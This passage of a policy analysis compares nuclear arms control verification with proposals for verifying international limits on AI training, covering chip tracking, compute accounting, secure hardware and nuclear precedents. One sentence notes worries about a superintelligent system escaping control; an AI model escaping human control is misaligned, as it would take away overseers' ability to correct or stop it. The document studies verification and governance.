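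The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty is 12.5 units instead of 25, that chance has to exceed 80 percent. If the penalty is less than 10, even certain detection will not deter the cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States did spend five years accusing Russia of building a banned missile before leaving the INF Treaty.

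In Coe and Vaynman's own model, a government can try to arm in secret over many rounds. Leaving out a discount for delay, the condition for deterring it is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value of the deal to both sides compared with having no deal. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheat can be made to lose, since the deal ends if the arming succeeds or if the other side notices a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

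In the model, the two governments could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of any cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. So a complete ban can make a missed violation more serious, even though it makes a breach easier to prove, as in the INF Treaty. The INF parties could accept that risk because both kept large arsenals of other nuclear weapons.

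### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect his life and rule. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters.

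The sites in Iraq that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for the regime to open. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

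This is good evidence that a government can refuse inspections even when it has no banned weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman also say that the war would not have happened if inspections had carried no such risk. That is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and an American government trying to remove Saddam might not have accepted a clean report.

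Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because it was weak. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had sunk to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the promise was worth. France would not accept limits on armies and aircraft without inspections. Both governments knew inspections could work, because Allied officials had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War. The naval treaties avoided the problem because governments could count battleships without inspectors.

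As early as 1951, a CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* describes American proposals for inspections that Washington would not have considered safe for itself. Washington made these proposals because it expected Moscow to refuse and look unreasonable. In 1964 the United States publicly demanded extensive inspections as part of a freeze on missiles and bombers, while its officials decided that inspections of some production sites were against American interests.

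The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending was caused by the danger of exposure. Governments also disagreed about which forces to limit and at what level. Coe and Vaynman reply to one rival explanation, domestic opposition, by arguing that without the danger of exposure, leaders could have accepted whatever inspections the most suspicious politicians demanded. This reply works for opponents who are worried about cheating, but less well for those who want the weapons and use cheating as an argument.

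### Telling weapons from civilian goods

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by two features. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might discover.

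They studied 24 technologies and divided them into 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: agreements possible with close inspection or a narrow scope |
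| Many uses | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside, but an inspector who spends a week in one learns little about the country's army or navy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

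Satellites became harder to limit by treaty as they became more useful. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify the purpose of Soviet satellites fairly well, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

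*Dual Use Deception* also complicates the earlier paper's explanation of SALT I. Coe and Vaynman say that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 missile freeze had failed because satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the United States had already identified the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962, but could not distinguish the space programme from the missile programme because both used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept their missiles in silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites. Better satellites and more recognisable missiles probably both helped, but it is hard to say which mattered more because they arrived in the same years.

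Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the worst combination of features. Military AI will look like civilian AI, and both will be in use almost everywhere, so inspectors would need deep access and could learn much that was unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit others' use of AI instead of their possession of it. Governments could observe harmful actions more easily, but they could respond only after the damage.

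Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is less reliable for proposals to limit chips and training runs, because their 24 technologies are all weapons or the vehicles and platforms that carry them. They deliberately left out production methods and components such as microprocessors. They say including these would have strengthened their case, because most are hard to tell apart and widely used, and no international agreement limits them. But they also say governments had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence that inspection would have been impossible.

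### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

For three decades the Soviet Union rejected nearly every proposal for foreign inspectors on its territory. It called President Eisenhower's 1955 plan for mutual surveillance flights a cover for spying, and in the test ban talks of 1963 it would accept no more than three inspections a year. Ideology does not fully explain these refusals, since in 1959 Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they posed no danger to its military secrets.

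In August 1985, five months after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union agreed to let IAEA inspectors into some of its civilian nuclear plants. American officials welcomed the step but noted that Moscow would choose the plants and that they were the least sensitive kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Nuclear Plant Checks; U.S. Cautiously Welcomes Offer*.

The more important change came a year later and concerned ordinary military forces. Thirty-five countries had been meeting in Stockholm since January 1984 to discuss how to reduce the risk of war in Europe, and Western governments wanted the right to inspect military activity on the ground. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, debated such inspections in August 1986. Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator, argued that they would also let Moscow learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev,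 the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and would "see all that shame", but the political members outvoted him.

The leadership then sent Akhromeyev to Stockholm to announce the new policy. He addressed the conference in civilian clothes, then put on his uniform to answer questions at a news conference (Los Angeles Times, *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*). In the agreement that followed in September, the Soviet Union accepted automatic inspections of conventional forces deep inside its territory for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

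The agreement allowed very few inspections. Lundin considers it mainly a breakthrough in principle and adds that military leaders in several countries, not only in Moscow, had resisted it. Hotta (2021) attributes the Soviet decision to three people working together: Gorbachev, the negotiator in Stockholm, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience when he took the job.

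In the missile talks of 1987, the Soviets asked for more inspection than the Americans wanted. American negotiators proposed stationing inspectors at the gates of missile factories, and the Soviets offered to let them inside. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) reports that declassified records from that year contain proposals for even more intrusive inspections, mostly from the Soviet side. Coe and Vaynman think some of the offers were bluffs.

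The offers were awkward for Washington, which had begun the decade by demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a treaty became likely, officials realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit American defence plants. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets demand to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

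The final treaty limited inspectors to listed sites. American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk factory had to tell the banned SS-20 from the legal SS-25 by their second stages, because the first stages were identical. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the container without showing the missile's other details. The Soviets continued to watch the scanner closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

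Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". By his account, inspectors threatened the reputations of Soviet commanders more than the country's defence. Soviet military secrets had probably not changed much since the talks broke down in 1983, but the new leaders thought that exposing some of them would do less harm than their predecessors had feared. Gorbachev could accept inspection without trusting the Americans to keep the treaty, provided he believed that what their inspectors saw would not weaken his country.

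This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory but makes it harder to use for prediction. If a new leader can, within 18 months, revise the estimated harm from exposure, outsiders cannot work out that harm from the technology alone. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

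### Scores for 31 agreements

If governments set inspections only by how dangerous a weapon is, the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest checks. Wan and colleagues tested this idea with the verification scores in *Trust but Quantify*, which run from 0 to 100. The scores give the most weight, 2.0 each, to the number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access. Whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover are weighted 1.5 each. The scores give less weight to whether the inspectors are independent of the parties and to what the agreement says about national technical means.

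Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points more than agreements on low-risk ones. But the gap between START I (58.69) and the Biological Weapons Convention (18.82) is almost three times as large, even though both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, scored 36.47, more than the average for high-risk weapons.

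Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry, meaning that each side can insist on strict checks of the other, explains the highest scores better than danger does. This is plausible, but the score does not measure symmetry, which the team inferred from the top-ranked agreements. The 2015 Iran deal, which came fourth with 48.82, fits poorly because inspectors checked only Iran's promises about its nuclear programme. Iran accepted because it wanted relief from sanctions, so a large enough reward may sometimes replace symmetry.

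The score also measures what agreements provide for, which can differ from what happens in practice. New START scored almost as high as START I, but its inspections stopped in 2020. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35 even though it provides for on-site inspections. The team developed the method over two days, so it was sensible to build an online tool that lets users change the weights and see how the rankings change. For frontier AI, Wan and colleagues expect that governments could agree more easily on reporting and on checks that start automatically than on deep access to models or training data.

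### Can better monitoring make a deal harder?

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help, because a government that can see more from outside needs less access. Daley agrees but warns that AI could also make any remaining access riskier to grant. The argument in *Proving the Negative* (August 2026) has three parts.

Daley begins by applying Coe and Vaynman's problem to data centres. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

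The second warning is that AI analysis could reveal more than the shared data shows on its own. Suppose a laboratory sends a rival government only a weekly total of its chip use. An AI system could combine those totals with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published research to work out when the next model is due. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again with better systems years later, so the host has to consider what today's records might reveal then.

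Daley's third warning draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Instruments can show how likely a monitor is to miss a violation, but politicians decide how much risk to accept. Opponents of a test ban, for example, could insist that any possibility of muffling an explosion made the treaty unacceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about any imaginable way of hiding a training run.

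Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can speed up this cycle because it makes each piece of shared data more revealing.

The argument is plausible, but no government has tried an AI agreement that could test it. In the worked example, better analysis could make an agreement either easier or harder to reach. If it lets inspectors reach 40 percent detection with less access, the host's exposure might fall from 3 units to 2. If it lets them learn more from the same access, exposure might rise back to 6 and end the deal. The INF scanner illustrates the first outcome. However, its designers could limit what it measured, while a country that shares data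 on its computing cannot control what other information a rival combines with it.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is monitoring equipment that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the host check what was collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers the approach unproven against a government determined to spy. He also wants independent teams to test possible ways of cheating, so that politicians argue about measured rather than imagined risks.

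Panda and McKeon give related advice, and first warn against planning for the worst case. The more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to ignore extreme possibilities. American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike, and people who work on AI worry about a superintelligent system escaping control or a rival crossing a critical threshold first.

The advice is sound for small or unlikely violations, but it does not settle how much detection is enough. In the worked example, doubling the gain from cheating to 20 raises the required chance of detection from 40 to 80 percent. If a secret training run could give one country a lasting advantage, its rival would have good reason to demand a high chance of catching it. But the same demand could destroy a useful agreement if the likely advantage is a few months' lead. Governments would have to judge which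 is more likely before deciding how strict inspections should be.

Panda and McKeon also advise people working on AI verification to settle definitions and procedures carefully, bring together technical advisers and start technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. They propose an exchange among verification experts. Daley recommends joint testing before governments fix their negotiating positions, and suggests starting with unofficial or separate national exercises. He points to the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts, who worked together for two decades before the test ban treaty, but he thinks AI experts would need much shorter cycles.

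The history of the INF Treaty offers some support for starting work on verification early. In late 1983, just after the missile talks had collapsed, the US Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons, for ways to monitor factory gates. By 1986 Sandia was working on specific designs and had built a full-scale site to test them. When the Soviet leadership changed its mind about inspectors that summer, American negotiators already had engineers working on an alternative to "anytime, anywhere" inspections.

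## What would have to be built to verify limits on AI, and how long would it take?

Sandia's engineers had to tell one missile from another at a factory gate. To verify an AI agreement, engineers would have to find the chips that could train a dangerous model, then, without exposing model weights or customers' data, determine what those chips had computed. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but in late 2026 most of the equipment for checking what the chips do was still in prototype.

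*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Monitors must confirm that the work an operator declares follows the rules, and they must rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. The paper considers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so its methods would not apply to a university laboratory with a few dozen chips.

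### Why most designs start with chips

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), adds that the country under inspection would have to cooperate, because outsiders cannot reliably learn what it is computing.

AI chips are also expensive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Few organisations can afford thousands of such chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International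 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Those plants depend on specialised machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years by tracking these machines.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, and several sites can work together on one training run. A search might find a site with more than 50,000 AI chips, but a smaller one could pass for an ordinary data centre. Missing chips would be hard to find again because they leave no trace like the uranium particles that inspectors wipe from surfaces near an enrichment plant.

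| Check | What it can show | What the host gives away | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of existing chips | Who reports owning which chips, and where | The location and size of its computing capacity | Needs no new technology |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Customers and orders | Prototypes of remote location checks |
| Inspection of data centres | That the declared chips are there | The layout and security of the site | Possible now, if the host agrees |
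| Re-running samples of past work | That the chips did what the operator declared | Only an agreed answer, if the equipment works | Pilot equipment |
| Limits on data links | That a group of chips can't easily join a large training run | Cabling, but no code | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure hardware on or beside the chip | What ran on each chip | Whatever the device reports | Basic versions on sale, not proven against a hostile state |
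| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that staff know about | Possibly trade secrets | Usable now, effectiveness unknown |

### Finding and counting the chips

A register would require owners to report their chips and update the record whenever they sold or moved them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. Finding the millions of chips that companies bought before the register existed would be harder. Under MIRI's draft treaty, investigators would look for them using supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would probably miss some, just as the original INF declarations omitted the SS-23s in East Germany.

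New chips are easier to track, because inspectors could record them as they leave the factory and look for them again at the data centre. Alternatively, the chip could help confirm its own location. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Servers in other places can narrow down the area without revealing the exact building.

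The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments.

American concern about smuggling has pushed this technology forward. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide a way to check where the chips are. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that it could meet the requirement (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

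The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, both point to working prototypes of location checks on H100 chips. Google reportedly already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). These examples show that location checks can work when the chip's owner cooperates. They are weaker evidence that the checks would work against a government that has the chips in its own buildings and can spend billions on deceiving the monitors.

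Inspectors at a declared data centre would check that a random sample of the listed chips was present. They could then install cameras and guard the exits to stop anyone removing chips between visits. Governments could make this cheaper by concentrating chips at fewer sites, since companies can own and use chips that are kept in someone else's building.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backup. International inspectorates have worked in a similar way. In the Uppsala data, these inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspect each other directly.

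### Accounting for computing time

Counting chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it used the chips for. The next step is to have operators log every job, so that monitors can compare the log with the computing time available.

A chip-hour is one chip running for an hour, so a site with 10,000 chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed in a common training format. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes about 694,000 chip-hours.

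If monitors can verify 98 percent of the site's work, 4,800 chip-hours a day remain unverified. An operator who could use all of that time for a secret run would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 145 days. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unverified 2 percent would be enough to reach that total in about two weeks. Large data centres therefore need much more exact accounting than small ones, and the same is true of reprocessing plants.

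A government could also combine unexplained time at several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart consider sites with around 5,000 chips large enough to matter, because a government hiding a run would probably spread it out.

### Re-running the work

A log is useful only if its entries are true. The most direct test is to rerun part of a job and check whether the result matches. Doing this without giving a rival the model is difficult, but *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a way.

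In this design, devices called network taps copy the data that passes between the operator's machines. The operator keeps the copies, and the other country receives only a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but if the operator later altered a copy, its hash would no longer match the one the other country holds.

The other country then picks records at random. The operator feeds the originals into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre, made up of at least three small clusters, including one trusted by each country and one trusted by a third party. Each cluster repeats the calculation, and equipment at the exit compares the results. If the results match, the other country receives a short answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the job followed the rules.

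Cankaya cites a similar system built by nuclear experts, CIVET, which measures the radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. For AI, both countries would also need to trust the software inside the sealed computers. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how different parties can inspect the same code for such a check.

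Random sampling lets monitors check a data centre by repeating only a small share of its work. Suppose the data centre records a million tasks a day and one in every thousand breaks the rules. If monitors re-run 3,000 random tasks, or 0.3 percent of the total, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation on the first day (1 − 0.999^3,000).

False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed violations. If honest work failed to match once in 10,000 checks, for example because of a faulty component, 3,000 checks a day would produce about two false alarms a week. Cankaya warns that treating each one as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, while dismissing them all as malfunctions would give a cheat an excuse. The two countries would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

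Some mismatches come from rounding. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. The sealed computers could then reproduce the calculation exactly.

In 2026 engineers began building parts of such systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These details come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which gives no results from either project. Both projects are far smaller than the data centres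 that full systems would have to monitor.

### Limiting links and adding secure hardware

Monitors could also make large training runs physically difficult by limiting how much data chips can send. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of gradients at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. Chips that only answer users' questions mostly send out text, and a million words is about six megabytes.

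Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run models for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the equipment and cables, but not any code. This is one of the more practical ideas, but researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so the limit on outside connections would have to be tight enough to allow for that.

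Secure hardware could provide more detail. In one family of designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a separate processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor can compare the AI chip's memory with the job the operator declared, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it can destroy the chip.

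Some Nvidia chips already have confidential computing, a feature that can restrict a machine to code that both parties have approved while keeping each party's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart think confidential computing may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. Each country would also have to trust the manufacturer. China would have reason to suspect a hidden weakness in a chip designed in the United States, and the United States would suspect one in a Chinese chip. Cankaya's design avoids this problem because it does not require either country to trust a processor it did not make, even after inspecting it.

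Hardware that can report on a chip may also be able to switch it off. That would help enforce an agreement, but it would give great power to whoever controlled the switch. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### What people can report

Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could begin with little preparation. They may also reveal things that devices at declared data centres would not record, such as a secret site or a ban on discussing a certain project. Governments would have to protect people who came forward, including from their own governments, and limit what they could disclose so that the programmes were not used to steal trade secrets.

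Baker and colleagues point out that how well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme had more than 50,000 employees, yet no senior scientist defected for 16 years. A secret training run might need far fewer people.

### A threshold that keeps moving

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

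The upper threshold is low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models but could not train new ones at that scale.

The number of chips that a run needs is:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

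A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶), or about 29,000 chips. At the 2025 price, they would cost around $900 million. But better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer operations. The table shows how many chips would produce an equally capable model in later years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or one and a half times as efficient with less research. Both rates are assumptions, and the table holds chip speed constant.

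| Years later | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 8,600 |
| 4 | 360 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 120 | 3,800 |

At the faster rate, a developer could match the original model within the 10²⁴ limit after a little over four years. At the slower rate, it would take more than 11 years. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

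The IAEA puts the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb at 8 kg, and that amount doesn't shrink every year. An AI threshold, by contrast, would have to be lowered regularly to stay meaningful. MIRI's draft treaty lets the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect, but each cut would bring smaller sites under inspection.

The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This restriction would slow the fall in the number of chips needed for training, but would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. A researcher can develop a better algorithm without a large data centre, so inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

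The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the computation used in frontier training runs has meanwhile doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If both trends continued, the largest runs would become easier to find, but the capabilities of older models would become easier to reproduce without being detected.

Cankaya thinks counting operations would not be enough even with a well-chosen threshold. A total reveals little about whether a model passed its safety tests or whether people are using it for something forbidden. It also doesn't measure how much a developer can improve a model after its initial training, a limitation Scher and Thiergart recognise in their own focus on large training runs. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify each computing job. That would let governments check many more kinds of rule, but it needs the least mature equipment,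 whereas a simple limit on chips could start with inspectors and cameras.

### Lead times

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that physical inspections could begin immediately and that engineers could design and test one version of the FlexHEG device in less than two years. A version that only confirms a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Building stronger security into new AI chips would take at least two years, and it would take more than another year for those chips to make up most of the world's supply. They expected the great majority of verification methods to need years of research before use.

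Two years later, the field has pilot equipment but no system ready for use between rival governments. The estimates may still be right, because they assumed strong political support. Amodo recounts that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers were still asking the US government to back work on verification tools.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate used pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons even after those five years, because weapons move around and armed forces would not want to show a rival how the weapons work.

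Cankaya's design requirement, in a paper of June 2026, is that deployment should take "weeks or months, not years", so the design uses existing types of component. This is not a forecast of when the design will be ready, and the paper lists many unsolved problems, such as how to stop the sealed computers from leaking secrets. The most recent assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is by a group that includes researchers working on both countries. It says the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

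If the United States and China reached an agreement soon, they could probably start counting chips at declared sites within a year. The American agency that carried out INF inspections started them a little over five months after it was created, though it had a finished treaty and far fewer objects to find. Developing ways to check what the chips compute, even when a government is determined to cheat, would probably take another two to five years of well-funded work. Engineers could do much of that work before an agreement.

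Scher and Thiergart argue that wider access can often make up for missing technology. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. This would save time but expose more of the host's secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman blame for the failure of many earlier talks. A government might accept inspectors who count chips and check cables years before it accepts any who can examine its code.

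### Cost and secrecy compared with the nuclear case

Baker concluded in 2023 that the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to levels that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. Baker considered only training runs on large numbers of specialised chips. The conclusion holds only if engineers first develop secure, affordable methods of checking chips without exposing private data, and if governments start early with a limited verification system that they can expand.

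Baker notes that nearly all countries have told the IAEA where their civilian nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Revealing the location of a data centre seems no worse. Governments have also accepted foreign inspectors and equipment close to sensitive nuclear technology. But someone who gets access to a model's weights can copy the whole model, a risk that inspectors looking at missile canisters did not pose. The pilots of 2026 have not yet met the first condition, which matters so much because of this risk.

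Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would directly cost no more than nuclear safeguards, counting both the inspectors' budget and the interruptions to the sites. The estimate leaves out the cost of making secure hardware and any loss of computing speed. Baker thought research and a narrow set of rules could in theory keep both acceptable too.

Verification equipment could easily become the larger expense. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For the 29,000 chips in the example above, 10 percent would be about $90 million, so equipping two such clusters would cost more than the IAEA's 2022 verification budget of about $150 million. At 1 percent, that budget would equip about 16 clusters. Either amount is small compared with the price of the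 chips, and the owners could pay it as part of building a data centre.

The number of sites will probably affect inspection costs more. Baker's estimate covers large-scale training in data centres and assumes that developers cannot get around the rules by using ordinary computer chips. If better algorithms let a developer replace 29,000 chips with 1,100 in three years, inspectors would have to visit many more places to provide the same assurance.

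## Which nuclear precedents do AI proposals copy, and how far have governments got?

Researchers and companies have borrowed from almost every stage of nuclear history, including the plan that failed in 1946. Hatz describes three of the best-known proposals: the non-proliferation bargain that Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* of the same year, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The table lists these with three others.

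| Proposal | Nuclear precedent | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate (OpenAI's founders) | IAEA | An authority inspects and audits AI projects above a threshold of compute or capability |
| Non-proliferation bargain (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | NPT | The leading countries keep dangerous AI from spreading, accept rules on their own use of it and share its benefits |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Atoms for Peace | Members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stay out |
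| International monopoly | Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan | One international body does the most dangerous work, and nobody else may |
| Draft treaty (MIRI) | US–Soviet arms treaties, with the near-worldwide reach of the NPT | Countries ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence, and monitor chips |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Nuclear deterrence | No agreement: each power can sabotage a rival that tries to dominate through superintelligence |

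### Copies of the non-proliferation regime

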